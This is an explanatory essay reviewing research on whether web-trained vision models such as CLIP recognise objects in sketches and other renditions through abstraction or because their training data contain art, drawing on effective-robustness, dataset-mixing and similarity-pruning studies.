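# Do web-trained models recognise objects in art by abstraction or because their training data contain art?

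## The question and what each answer predicts

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. For most of the history of computer vision, researchers built and tested programs for this task on photographs. People can recognise a dog in a photograph, an oil painting, a cartoon or a few pencil lines. Recognising objects however they are depicted is called the cross-depiction problem, and for a long time no program handled it well.

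That began to change around 2021, with models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, usually with captions. These models label paintings and sketches far more accurately than models trained on photographs alone. One explanation, abstraction, is that they may have learned a concept of a dog that works in any style, including styles absent from training. The other is coverage: the web may be so full of art that the training data already included a great many drawings of dogs.

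### The cross-depiction problem

In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) collected photographs and artworks of 50 kinds of object. They trained a range of recognition methods on 30 images of each kind, using photographs, artworks or a mixture. The strongest method on photographs was a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters. It had already trained on a large set of other photographs. After training on the study's photographs, it labelled 97% of new photographs and 73% of artworks correctly. An older method that counts small local patterns in the image fell from 84% on photographs to 44% on artworks.

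The paper concluded that no current method coped. One model was a partial exception. It represents an object as parts in a spatial arrangement, stores two alternative appearances for each part, and scored 85% on photographs and 83% on art. But when it also had to locate the object in the image, its score on the usual precision measure fell from 89 on photographs to 71 on art, so the conclusion more or less holds.

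Objects in art are hard to recognise because a program that relies on surface appearance will tend to sort pictures by medium before it sorts them by object. Cai and colleagues compared the average image of each object in each medium, using raw pixels. In about two thirds of the comparisons, two different objects in the same medium were closer together than the same object in two media.

Cai and colleagues' results already contained a hint of the coverage explanation. Mixing artworks into the 30 training images raised the neural network's score on art from 73% to 87%. In a harder test, finding people in artworks, tuning a network on art instead of photographs raised its precision from 26 to 40. Cai and colleagues had reservations about this solution because the range of possible depictions has no limit. They argued that learning the specifics of each one is a poor plan, and that the real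 problem is to find what all depictions of a horse, for example, have in common.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most experiments on this question retrain CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. At each training step, the model takes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and computes the similarity between every image's list and every caption's list, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Training then adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatched pairs less similar. Nobody labels the images as photographs or drawings, so a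 pencil sketch captioned "my spaniel" goes through the same procedure as a snapshot with that caption.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes each possible answer as a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose list of numbers is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the test's labelled examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark. That matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

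Radford and colleagues call a test "zero-shot" when the model did not train on that dataset. The objects and styles may still be familiar, since CLIP may have seen many dog sketches in training before its first sketch test. Radford and colleagues leaned towards coverage themselves, writing that CLIP tries to get around the brittleness of deep learning in the hope that, with such a large and varied training set, everything will be "effectively in-distribution", meaning similar to the training data. They called this assumption naive because CLIP did poorly on handwritten digits, which were almost entirely absent from its training data.

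### The test sets

The version of ImageNet relevant here has 1,000 object classes. Its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so models trained on it serve as the photograph-only comparison group. Some renditions got in anyway, including many in the triceratops class, since there are no photographs of living triceratops.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Most came from Flickr, found with search words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". The set includes photographs of three-dimensional objects, such as plush dogs, as well as flat pictures. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of those 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes partly by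 how easily they could find renditions, preferring strawberries to radiators. This matters for the present question because a web-scale training set is also most likely to contain drawings of objects that people often draw and post.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch to measure whether a model can extrapolate beyond its training domain. As they describe in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, the dataset has 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They ran Google Image searches for "sketch of" each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. Where fewer than 50 images were left, they added flipped and rotated versions. AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified 12% of the sketches correctly.

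The third collection, DomainNet, comes from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018). It has 345 categories of common object, each in six forms: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, quick doodles by players of an online drawing game, and photographs. *Learning to Combine* (2020) reports that it has around 0.6 million images. Because every category appears in all six forms, an experimenter can keep the type of object the same and change only the style.

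Apart from the doodles, all these renditions came from image searches or, for the most part, from Flickr. That hardly matters for a model trained on ImageNet, but a web-trained model's training images come from the web too, just like the test images.

### Effective robustness

A better model usually does better on everything, so a high score on sketches may only show that a model is better in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, which uses a different kind of image. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

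Their remedy is to ask what an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would score. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet in the normal way, plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard set, and fitted a straight line. (Both axes use the logit scale, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%.) If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for standard accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

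ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line gives 35% on sketches for models with 76% on ImageNet. A model with 76% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 25 points, while an ordinary model sits at zero.

None of the seven natural shifts in that study's main analysis was a set of renditions. Radford and colleagues applied the measure to a group of seven shifts that included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and their zero-shot models were well above the line on average. Effective robustness alone cannot explain this result, because the line comes from models trained on photographs, for which a sketch is a real departure. Whether a sketch is a departure for CLIP depends on what was in its training data. A model could have a large ρ because it abstracts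 or because it has seen many sketches.

### Four levels of overlap

"Already seen" could mean several things. Suppose the test image is a pencil sketch of a dog, and the model's training data contain plenty of dog photographs. The data may also contain a near copy of that sketch, perhaps the same file at another size, or no near copy but many other sketches of dogs. If they contain sketches of chairs and bridges but none of dogs, the image is an unseen-combination test, because the model has seen the object and the style but never together. If they contain no sketches at all, it is an unseen-style test.

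| Sketches in the training data | If abstraction is right | If coverage is right |
|---|---|---|
| A near copy of the test sketch | Correct; deleting the copy changes little | Correct, perhaps thanks to the copy |
| Other sketches of dogs | Correct | Correct; the image is familiar material |
| Sketches of other objects, none of dogs | Nearly as accurate as with dog sketches | Less accurate, by an amount that depends on the version of coverage |
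| None, though perhaps paintings and cartoons | Some loss, but far above a photograph-only model | About as poor as a photograph-only model |

Both answers predict success in the top two rows, so success there does not distinguish between them. A web-scale model on a standard test will usually fall in one of these rows. Results from the lower half can distinguish the answers, as can the change in accuracy when researchers delete training images and so move the model down a row.

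Two versions of the coverage explanation make different predictions in the third row. In the strict version, a model needs sketches of dogs to recognise a sketched dog, and sketches of chairs don't help. In the looser version, the model can learn to handle pencil lines from sketches of any objects and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs. The looser version already involves some abstraction, because the model has to separate the object from the style to recombine them.

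Tests of the fourth row gave poor results before web-scale models. In *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, Boulton and Hall (2019) used PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. A plain AlexNet scored 56% on sketches and 88% on photographs when each was the style left out. Complex methods designed for such tests added only a few points. The photograph score is somewhat inflated because the network was pretrained on ImageNet and had already seen many photographs. The sketch score is well above the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. Boulton and Hall concluded that these networks rely on texture and that recognition across styles needs representations of structure and shape. But PACS training used only a few thousand pictures in three styles, so the result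 doesn't show what a network would learn from millions of pictures in hundreds of styles.

### Why the two answers can both be true

A network very likely learns a depiction-invariant concept by seeing varied depictions. If dogs appear in the training data as photographs, etchings and comic strips, all with captions that mention a dog, then fur texture no longer reliably predicts the caption, but the outline and the arrangement of the parts still do. In that case, the model learned the abstraction because its training data covered many kinds of depiction.

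Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues distorted the ImageNet photographs by chaining simple edits and by passing them through image-processing networks whose internal workings they had randomly altered. Training on the distorted photographs along with the clean ones cut the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, with no artwork added. Pretraining on roughly ten times as many labelled images, without that added variety, cut it only to 62.8%. So variation can teach a network to ignore surface appearance even when the variation looks nothing like art. However, the network trained on distorted photographs still got more than half of the renditions wrong, against 8% of the ordinary images.

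The result of the obvious experiment, deleting all the art and retraining, is hard to interpret. Web datasets contain many renditions, so the deletion removes both the dog sketches and most of the variety from which a model could have learned to disregard style. If accuracy on sketches then collapses, CLIP needed art, but we still don't know whether it had learned pencil sketches in particular or had learned from art in general what makes a dog a dog. Withholding one style while keeping the others would help distinguish these possibilities, though the result will probably still be a matter of how far accuracy falls.

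People are the usual proof that abstraction is possible, and the best-known evidence is a study of one boy. *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes a child who learned his words from toys and other solid objects, and whose parents kept pictures away from him and never named one in his hearing. He still saw a Japanese print on a wall and billboards along the roads, and six times he got hold of a picture book or glimpsed a baby-food label. Testing began at about 19 months, soon after he saw a horse on television and shouted "dog". He was shown 21 pictures, and the line drawing of an object nearly always came before its photograph, so that he could not carry a name over from photograph to drawing. Two judges who had not been at the sessions used the tapes to identify which object he was naming, and for the line drawings they did far better than chance.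 A single child can show that the ability is possible, but not that it is typical, and *Pictorial Perception and Culture* (Scientific American, 1972) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments in Africa, that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. The boy had also spent his life looking at solid objects from every side, which a model cannot do with any collection of captioned images.

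## Comparing models trained on different data

Researchers can test the two explanations by comparing the scores of models trained on different collections, without deciding which training images are art. The main studies of this kind, which date from 2021 to 2024, agree that a model's training images matter far more for robustness than its training method.

### CLIP against an ImageNet model of equal accuracy

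Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Both label 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. They tested CLIP zero-shot throughout, and the scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected as ImageNet's were | 64.3 | 70.1 |
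| ImageNet-R | Renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

CLIP leads by 51 points on ImageNet-R and by 35 on ImageNet-Sketch. (It scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.) But it also leads by 40 points on ObjectNet, which contains no art, so familiarity with art can't be the whole explanation of CLIP's robustness, even if it explains the results on renditions. The lead on ImageNet-A is larger still, but its makers used a ResNet-50 to choose the images, so the set was bound to be hard for a close relative of that model.

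Radford and colleagues reported that their zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. They said the cause might be the large and varied training set, the captions, or that a zero-shot model never trains on ImageNet and so can't learn patterns peculiar to it. In *CLIP*, the web page announcing the model, OpenAI's developers favoured the last explanation and compared models trained on a benchmark to a student who studies only past exam questions.

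"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" kept CLIP's image network fixed and fitted a new final classifier on ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage in effective robustness, averaged over seven test sets, almost disappeared. However, the refitted model still classified about 84% of ImageNet-R images correctly. Most of what CLIP had learned about renditions was in the image network and came from the web data.

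The result does not depend on OpenAI's private dataset. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists scores for a smaller CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, an open web dataset. This model scored lower than a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (63% against 77%) but higher on sketches (49% against 28%). However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed CLIP's advantage only on natural shifts, meaning test sets of unaltered images from a different source. On its other tests, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

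### Separating the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive objective, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions.

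They dismissed size because earlier work, by Taori and colleagues among others, had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line, with the same effective robustness. But a random tenth of a web dataset contains about the same proportion of drawings as the whole, so this finding doesn't show what happens when a larger collection adds kinds of picture that a smaller one lacks.

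To test the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. No suitable dataset existed, so they built ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release listed each image's web address, which they used to recover the original title, description and tags. After they removed images outside the standard training set and text containing profanity, 463,622 labelled images with Flickr text remained. One picture of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

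They then trained a CLIP model on the images and their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and their labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model scored about the same on the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. With scores that low, a small benefit from captions on sketches would be hard to see.

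Half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with an untrained image network and the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness didn't.

Fang and colleagues also took data that does make CLIP robust and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images from Flickr, and started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match differently edited versions of one picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million of the images, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9%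 and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

The last two candidate explanations, CLIP's test prompts and its contrastive training, did no better. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variations of the prompts, some of which surrounded the class name with random words. A few variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images showed little or no effective robustness.

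The remaining explanation was the training distribution, the mix of images that the model learned from. If so, captions help indirectly, by letting researchers collect a wide range of images without paying anyone to label them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and other web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not.

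The experiments give strong evidence against captions and the contrastive objective as explanations for the robustness, because they varied each while keeping the images fixed. The evidence that the web data are better because of their "diversity", as Fang and colleagues call it, is weaker. Fang and colleagues showed that training on YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet makes a model more robust, but the two datasets differ in many ways, and they did not isolate which difference is responsible.

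### Mixing web sources

If diversity were the cause, combining several web sources should help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources separately and then on mixtures of them. The sources were YFCC-15M, 15 million random pairs from LAION, 12 million pairs from assorted web pages (CC-12M), 12 million from selected Reddit forums (RedCaps), 15 million from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and 5 million from Wikipedia.

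No source was best on every test set, so a dataset's robustness can't be summed up in a single number. Models trained on all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock did much better than those trained on the other three.

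Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. Its robustness fell between that of a model trained on 15 million YFCC pairs and one trained on 15 million LAION pairs. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, so having fewer pairs from the better source did not explain the mixture's lower robustness. As they changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the predictions of two models, each trained on one source, gave nearly the same robustness as training on the mixture.

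They also offered a mathematical account. In their simplified setting there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of numbers x = yθ + noise. The vector θ is the direction in which that dataset's two classes differ. Suppose a linear classifier trains on data with direction θ and then takes two tests, with directions θ₁ (ordinary images, say) and θ₂ (sketches). After a transformation much like the logit, its two accuracies lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with

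slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁],

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test. The slope is steeper, and the model more robust, when the training direction is closer to that of the sketches. The amount of training data cancels out of the formula, which fits the finding that random subsampling leaves effective robustness alone. Mixing two datasets produces a weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the slope then lies between the two original slopes.

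This account describes the results well, but it doesn't allow for abstraction, because a linear classifier can only average what it gets from photographs and sketches. A deep network could in principle learn from both what a photographed dog and a sketched dog have in common, and a mixture might then beat either source alone. In these experiments it didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that adding any kind of variety to the training data makes CLIP more abstract.

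The evidence is limited because most of the training sets had at most 15 million image-text pairs, against 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP, and because the mixtures combined sources that were already varied. Nguyen and colleagues responded to the concern about scale by noting that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer lie on the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. This suggests that the trend holds at larger scales, but models might become better at recognising what depictions of an object have in common only with much more data.

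### Counting how often concepts appear

The studies so far compare whole datasets. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model does better on concepts that appear more often in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections. For classification tests, the concepts were the class names, such as "goldfish", and for the other tests they were mostly nouns from captions and prompts.

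To count the training examples of each concept, they first searched the captions, after reducing words to their dictionary forms. For a concept of several words, they kept captions containing all of them. They then ran an image-tagging model to find the pictures that showed the concept, and counted only pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched. Checking both mattered because captions often describe something other than what the image shows. In YFCC-15M, 36% of pairs had no concept in common between the caption and the picture, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

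Across ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its number of training examples, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept added five points (invented numbers), the next five points would take 100,000 pictures. Udandarao and colleagues concluded that "zero-shot" results depend heavily on the tested concepts being present in the training data. The straight lines are averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so they don't predict how well a model will do on any one concept.

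Models might also do better on common concepts because a dataset with more pictures of goldfish is more likely to include some that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took LAION-200M, the version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and deleted the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. A model trained on the remaining 150 million was substantially less accurate, but the straight-line relation between accuracy and concept frequency remained. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions and a deliberately different mix of concepts.

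They then built a test, Let It Wag!, from 130,000 web images of 290 concepts that were among the least frequent in the training sets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The larger models seemed to be closing the gap, with accuracy on the rare concepts rising about 1.6 times as fast as accuracy on ImageNet. Rarity probably isn't the only difficulty, because telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds is hard for people too.

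Udandarao and colleagues counted objects and other concepts, but not artistic styles. A cartoon goldfish and a photographed goldfish each add one to the count for "goldfish", and none of their 17 classification test sets is a set of renditions. Their result therefore shows that CLIP needs many examples of a thing to recognise it reliably, but does not show whether those examples must be in the same style as the test images. It also leaves open whether separate counts for dogs and for sketches would predict accuracy on sketched dogs. More common concepts may also appear in more styles, since a concept with a million pictures on the web has probably been drawn, painted and turned into clip art many times.

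### Photographs or artworks

Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that the training data matter. They don't show whether performance on renditions depends on the varied photographs or the artworks in the data, because changing the dataset changes both. For example, YFCC-15M probably has a wider range of photographs than ImageNet and also more art, since it comes from Flickr, like most of ImageNet-R.

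Nguyen and colleagues' results hint that web-trained models recognise objects in art because their training data contain art. The team describes the images in RedCaps as mostly photographs, and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet, the test of unusual photographs, but was not among the best sources for ImageNet-R. Varied photographs may therefore help mainly with other photographs. This evidence is weak because RedCaps also differs from the other sources in its subjects and captions, and there is no count of the artworks in each source. Hendrycks and colleagues' success with distorted photographs favours abstraction instead. Separating the two explanations requires training sets that differ only in how much art they contain.

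## Removing training images that resemble the test images

Five researchers in Tübingen suspected that CLIP might do well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R simply because its training data contain the test pictures, or pictures very like them. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, they made training sets that differ in a known way by taking a single web dataset and deleting the images that most resemble the test sets. They then trained CLIP again from scratch.

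### Copies of the test images

The team measured how alike two pictures are by computing the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produces for them. This similarity is 1 for identical pictures. They counted a training image as a near duplicate of a test image when the distance between their lists was under 0.05, which usually means the two are the same picture, slightly shifted or cropped.

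LAION-400M has near duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), while ImageNet's training set has near duplicates of 18 (0.04%). The difference is smaller for ImageNet-R, where LAION-400M has near duplicates of 297 of the 30,000 images and ImageNet's training set has near duplicates of 104. The order reverses for ImageNet's own 50,000 test photographs, where ImageNet's training set has near duplicates of 1,336 and LAION-400M has near duplicates of 70.

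Duplicates this rare can't explain much of CLIP's lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if CLIP recognised those 1,553 sketches only because it had trained on copies of them, removing the copies would lower its accuracy by about two points, and its lead is more than 20 points. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), a study of how CLIP models improve with size, cites earlier findings that duplicates don't change most test results much, possibly because the training data are so large and varied.

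Training images that resemble a test image without duplicating it are far more common. For 98% of the sketches and 88% of the ImageNet-R images, the closest picture in LAION-400M is more similar than any image in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rises with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly labelled 35% of the sketches that had nothing very similar in its training data (a similarity of about 0.38), and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate. This correlation doesn't show that similar training images cause the higher accuracy, because a sketch with nothing like it on the web may be an odd drawing, or a drawing of something rare, and so hard for any model.

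To look for a causal effect, the team ranked the images in LAION-200M by how close each was to its nearest test image. They deleted the closest 50, 100 or 150 million and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy on the test set fell much faster than when they deleted the same number at random. Deleting the farthest images reduced accuracy only slightly. A model trained on only the 100 million images closest to the sketches scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, against 48.6% for a model trained on all 200 million.

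The training images closest to ImageNet's test sets seem to help mainly with tests that resemble them, rather than being better training images in general. The team checked this with two test sets of digits, one handwritten and one of house numbers. The pattern often reversed on these, and deleting the images closest to the sketches or the ImageNet photographs sometimes improved the scores. But deleting 50 million images removes a quarter of the dataset, so it can't show whether the very closest images were the ones that mattered.

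### The similarity gap

To delete images more precisely, the team needed a rule for when a training image is too similar to a test image, and they based it on ImageNet. Sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet. If LAION's images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's are, the sketches would arguably be just as unfamiliar to a CLIP model trained on it.

The rule starts from each test image's nearest neighbour. For a training set D and a test image tᵢ, the similarity of the nearest neighbour is

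sᵢ(D) = max s(tᵢ, x), taken over all images x in D,

where s is the cosine similarity described above. The *similarity gap* between D and a test set T is the collection of these values for every test image:

S(D, T) = { sᵢ(D) : i = 1, …, |T| }.

The team wanted the largest part of LAION-200M that has the same similarity gap as ImageNet, test image by test image. They therefore deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image tᵢ,

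s(tᵢ, x) > sᵢ(ImageNet).

For example, one test image might be a pencil sketch of a teapot (the similarities here are invented). Its nearest neighbour in ImageNet is a photograph of a white teapot on a plain background, with a similarity of 0.60, which becomes the cut-off for this sketch. LAION-200M contains a resized copy of the sketch (0.97), another line drawing of a teapot (0.80), a clip-art teapot (0.66), a watercolour of a teapot in a cluttered kitchen (0.52) and a pencil drawing of a giraffe (0.35). The copy, the line drawing and the clip art are above the cut-off, so they are removed. The watercolour and the giraffe stay unless they exceed the cut-off for one of the other 50,888 test sketches, each of which has its own.

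This rule stops LAION from being closer to the sketches than ImageNet is, but it could leave LAION further away. To prevent that, the team first added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a teapot". The rule never deletes these images, because each cut-off is the similarity between a sketch and its closest ImageNet image. The white teapot therefore stays in the dataset, and the two similarity gaps are equal.

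### Scores after retraining

The team applied the rule to six test sets, one at a time and then all together, and trained a new CLIP model on each reduced dataset. The table shows the accuracy results relevant to renditions, in percent.

| Training images | Deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned for ImageNet's test photographs | 0.4 million | 68.62 | 49.58 | 72.74 |
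| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches and hardly at all on photographs. The drop on sketches is well beyond noise, since the four prunings for photograph test sets each changed the sketch score by less than one point. But it's small compared with CLIP's advantage over ordinary ImageNet-trained models. Based on the effective-robustness line, an ordinary model that scores 68% on ImageNet should get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The unpruned model was about 36 points above that and the pruned model is still about 30 points above it, so the deleted images accounted for around 15% of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

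The team repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's images and got the same pattern. When the training data were pruned for all six test sets, this version of the model scored 42% on sketches and 67% on ImageNet-R, compared with 28% and 40% for a ResNet-101. The team concluded that close resemblance between training and test images contributes to CLIP's performance but is not the main factor, and that the scale and diversity of its data let CLIP learn features that generalise better.

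The conclusion about near copies seems right, but the claim about what CLIP learned instead needs more evidence, and one result complicates it. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered the score on ImageNet-R by as much as pruning for ImageNet-R itself did, so the images deleted for resembling one test set had been helping CLIP with the other. The team attributed this to an overlap in style between the two test sets. If so, drawings can help CLIP with other drawings that they don't closely resemble, and plenty of drawings were still in the training data.

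### What the pruning left behind

The procedure uses a CLIP model to measure how similar images are, and CLIP is also the model under test. This could bias the deletion, because a measure that is less sensitive to style removes fewer drawings. If CLIP ignored style, it would place a photograph of a teapot about as close to a test sketch of a teapot as it would another drawing of one. The photograph in ImageNet would then set a high similarity cut-off, and many LAION drawings would fall below it and stay in the training set.

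The actual measure can't be that extreme, because it placed almost every test sketch closer to something in LAION than to anything in ImageNet. The team also cited earlier work in which CLIP's similarities agreed well with human judgements. When they recomputed the nearest-neighbour similarities with a larger CLIP model, the rank correlation with the original values was 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.90 for ImageNet-R. But the larger model is also a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, so it may well have the same blind spots. The team acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the removal of every highly similar image.

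The use of a single nearest neighbour is probably a bigger problem. The similarity gap measures only how close the closest training image comes to each sketch, so two models can have the same gap even if one was trained on far more images that resemble the sketches. For example, ImageNet might have one picture of a teapot with a similarity of 0.60 to a sketch, while LAION has thousands at 0.58. The team counted the images that reached at least 90% of a similarity cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch and found 131,000 in ImageNet and 8.9 million in the pruned LAION data, nearly 70 times as many. They expected these images to have had a large influence on CLIP's performance.

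ImageNet's own drawings also weaken the rule for some test images. The triceratops class contains many renditions, so the nearest ImageNet neighbour of a sketched triceratops is probably another drawing. That raises the cut-off, which makes LAION's drawings of the animal more likely to stay in the training set.

The team knew that their pruned data still contained sketches. They wrote that removing every sketch would be interesting, but that nobody could say exactly where the category ends, for example whether it should include tattoos or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. They therefore did not claim to have tested CLIP on a style absent from its training data.

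A year later, the same five researchers and two others measured how much art the pruned data contained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and ran it on the data that the earlier study had pruned for all six test sets. At least 6.4% of the images, or over 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. These are minimum figures because the researchers set the classifier to label an image a rendition only when its confidence was very high. At its normal setting, the share was 11.8% after pruning and 13.9% before. In ImageNet's training set, it was between 0.4% and 1.2%.

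By either count, at least three quarters of LAION-200M's renditions remained after pruning. The counts also imply that fewer than half of the deleted images were renditions. So although the pruned dataset matched ImageNet in how similar its closest image was to each test sketch, its share of art was still at least five times ImageNet's, and the dataset was about 150 times as large.

The count also helps explain the cruder experiment of deleting 50 million or more images. LAION-200M contains between 16 and 28 million renditions. Deleting the 50 million images closest to the sketches probably removed a large part of these renditions, and accuracy on sketches fell sharply. Deleting 8.3 million images removed far fewer, and accuracy fell by five points. Both results are consistent with CLIP's score on sketches depending on the total supply of art, but they don't prove it, because the larger deletion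 also removed tens of millions of other images.

### Familiar art or new combinations

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scores fell so little because the pruned data still contained art. They describe their later findings as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion, which was mostly their own. On this reading, the first study corrected for near copies but not for style coverage. A model trained on 11 million drawings, paintings and cartoons has processed many images with flat colours and pencil lines, so the style of a test sketch is familiar even if no training image closely resembles it. Other researchers have since taken up the explanation. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), for instance, treats style coverage as a possible source of the strong zero-shot scores that people often credit to CLIP itself.

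The count alone shows only that this explanation is possible. CLIP might have done nearly as well on sketches if those 11 million renditions had also been removed, because it would still have had well over 100 million photographs to learn from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore base their challenge on both the count and retraining CLIP without renditions.

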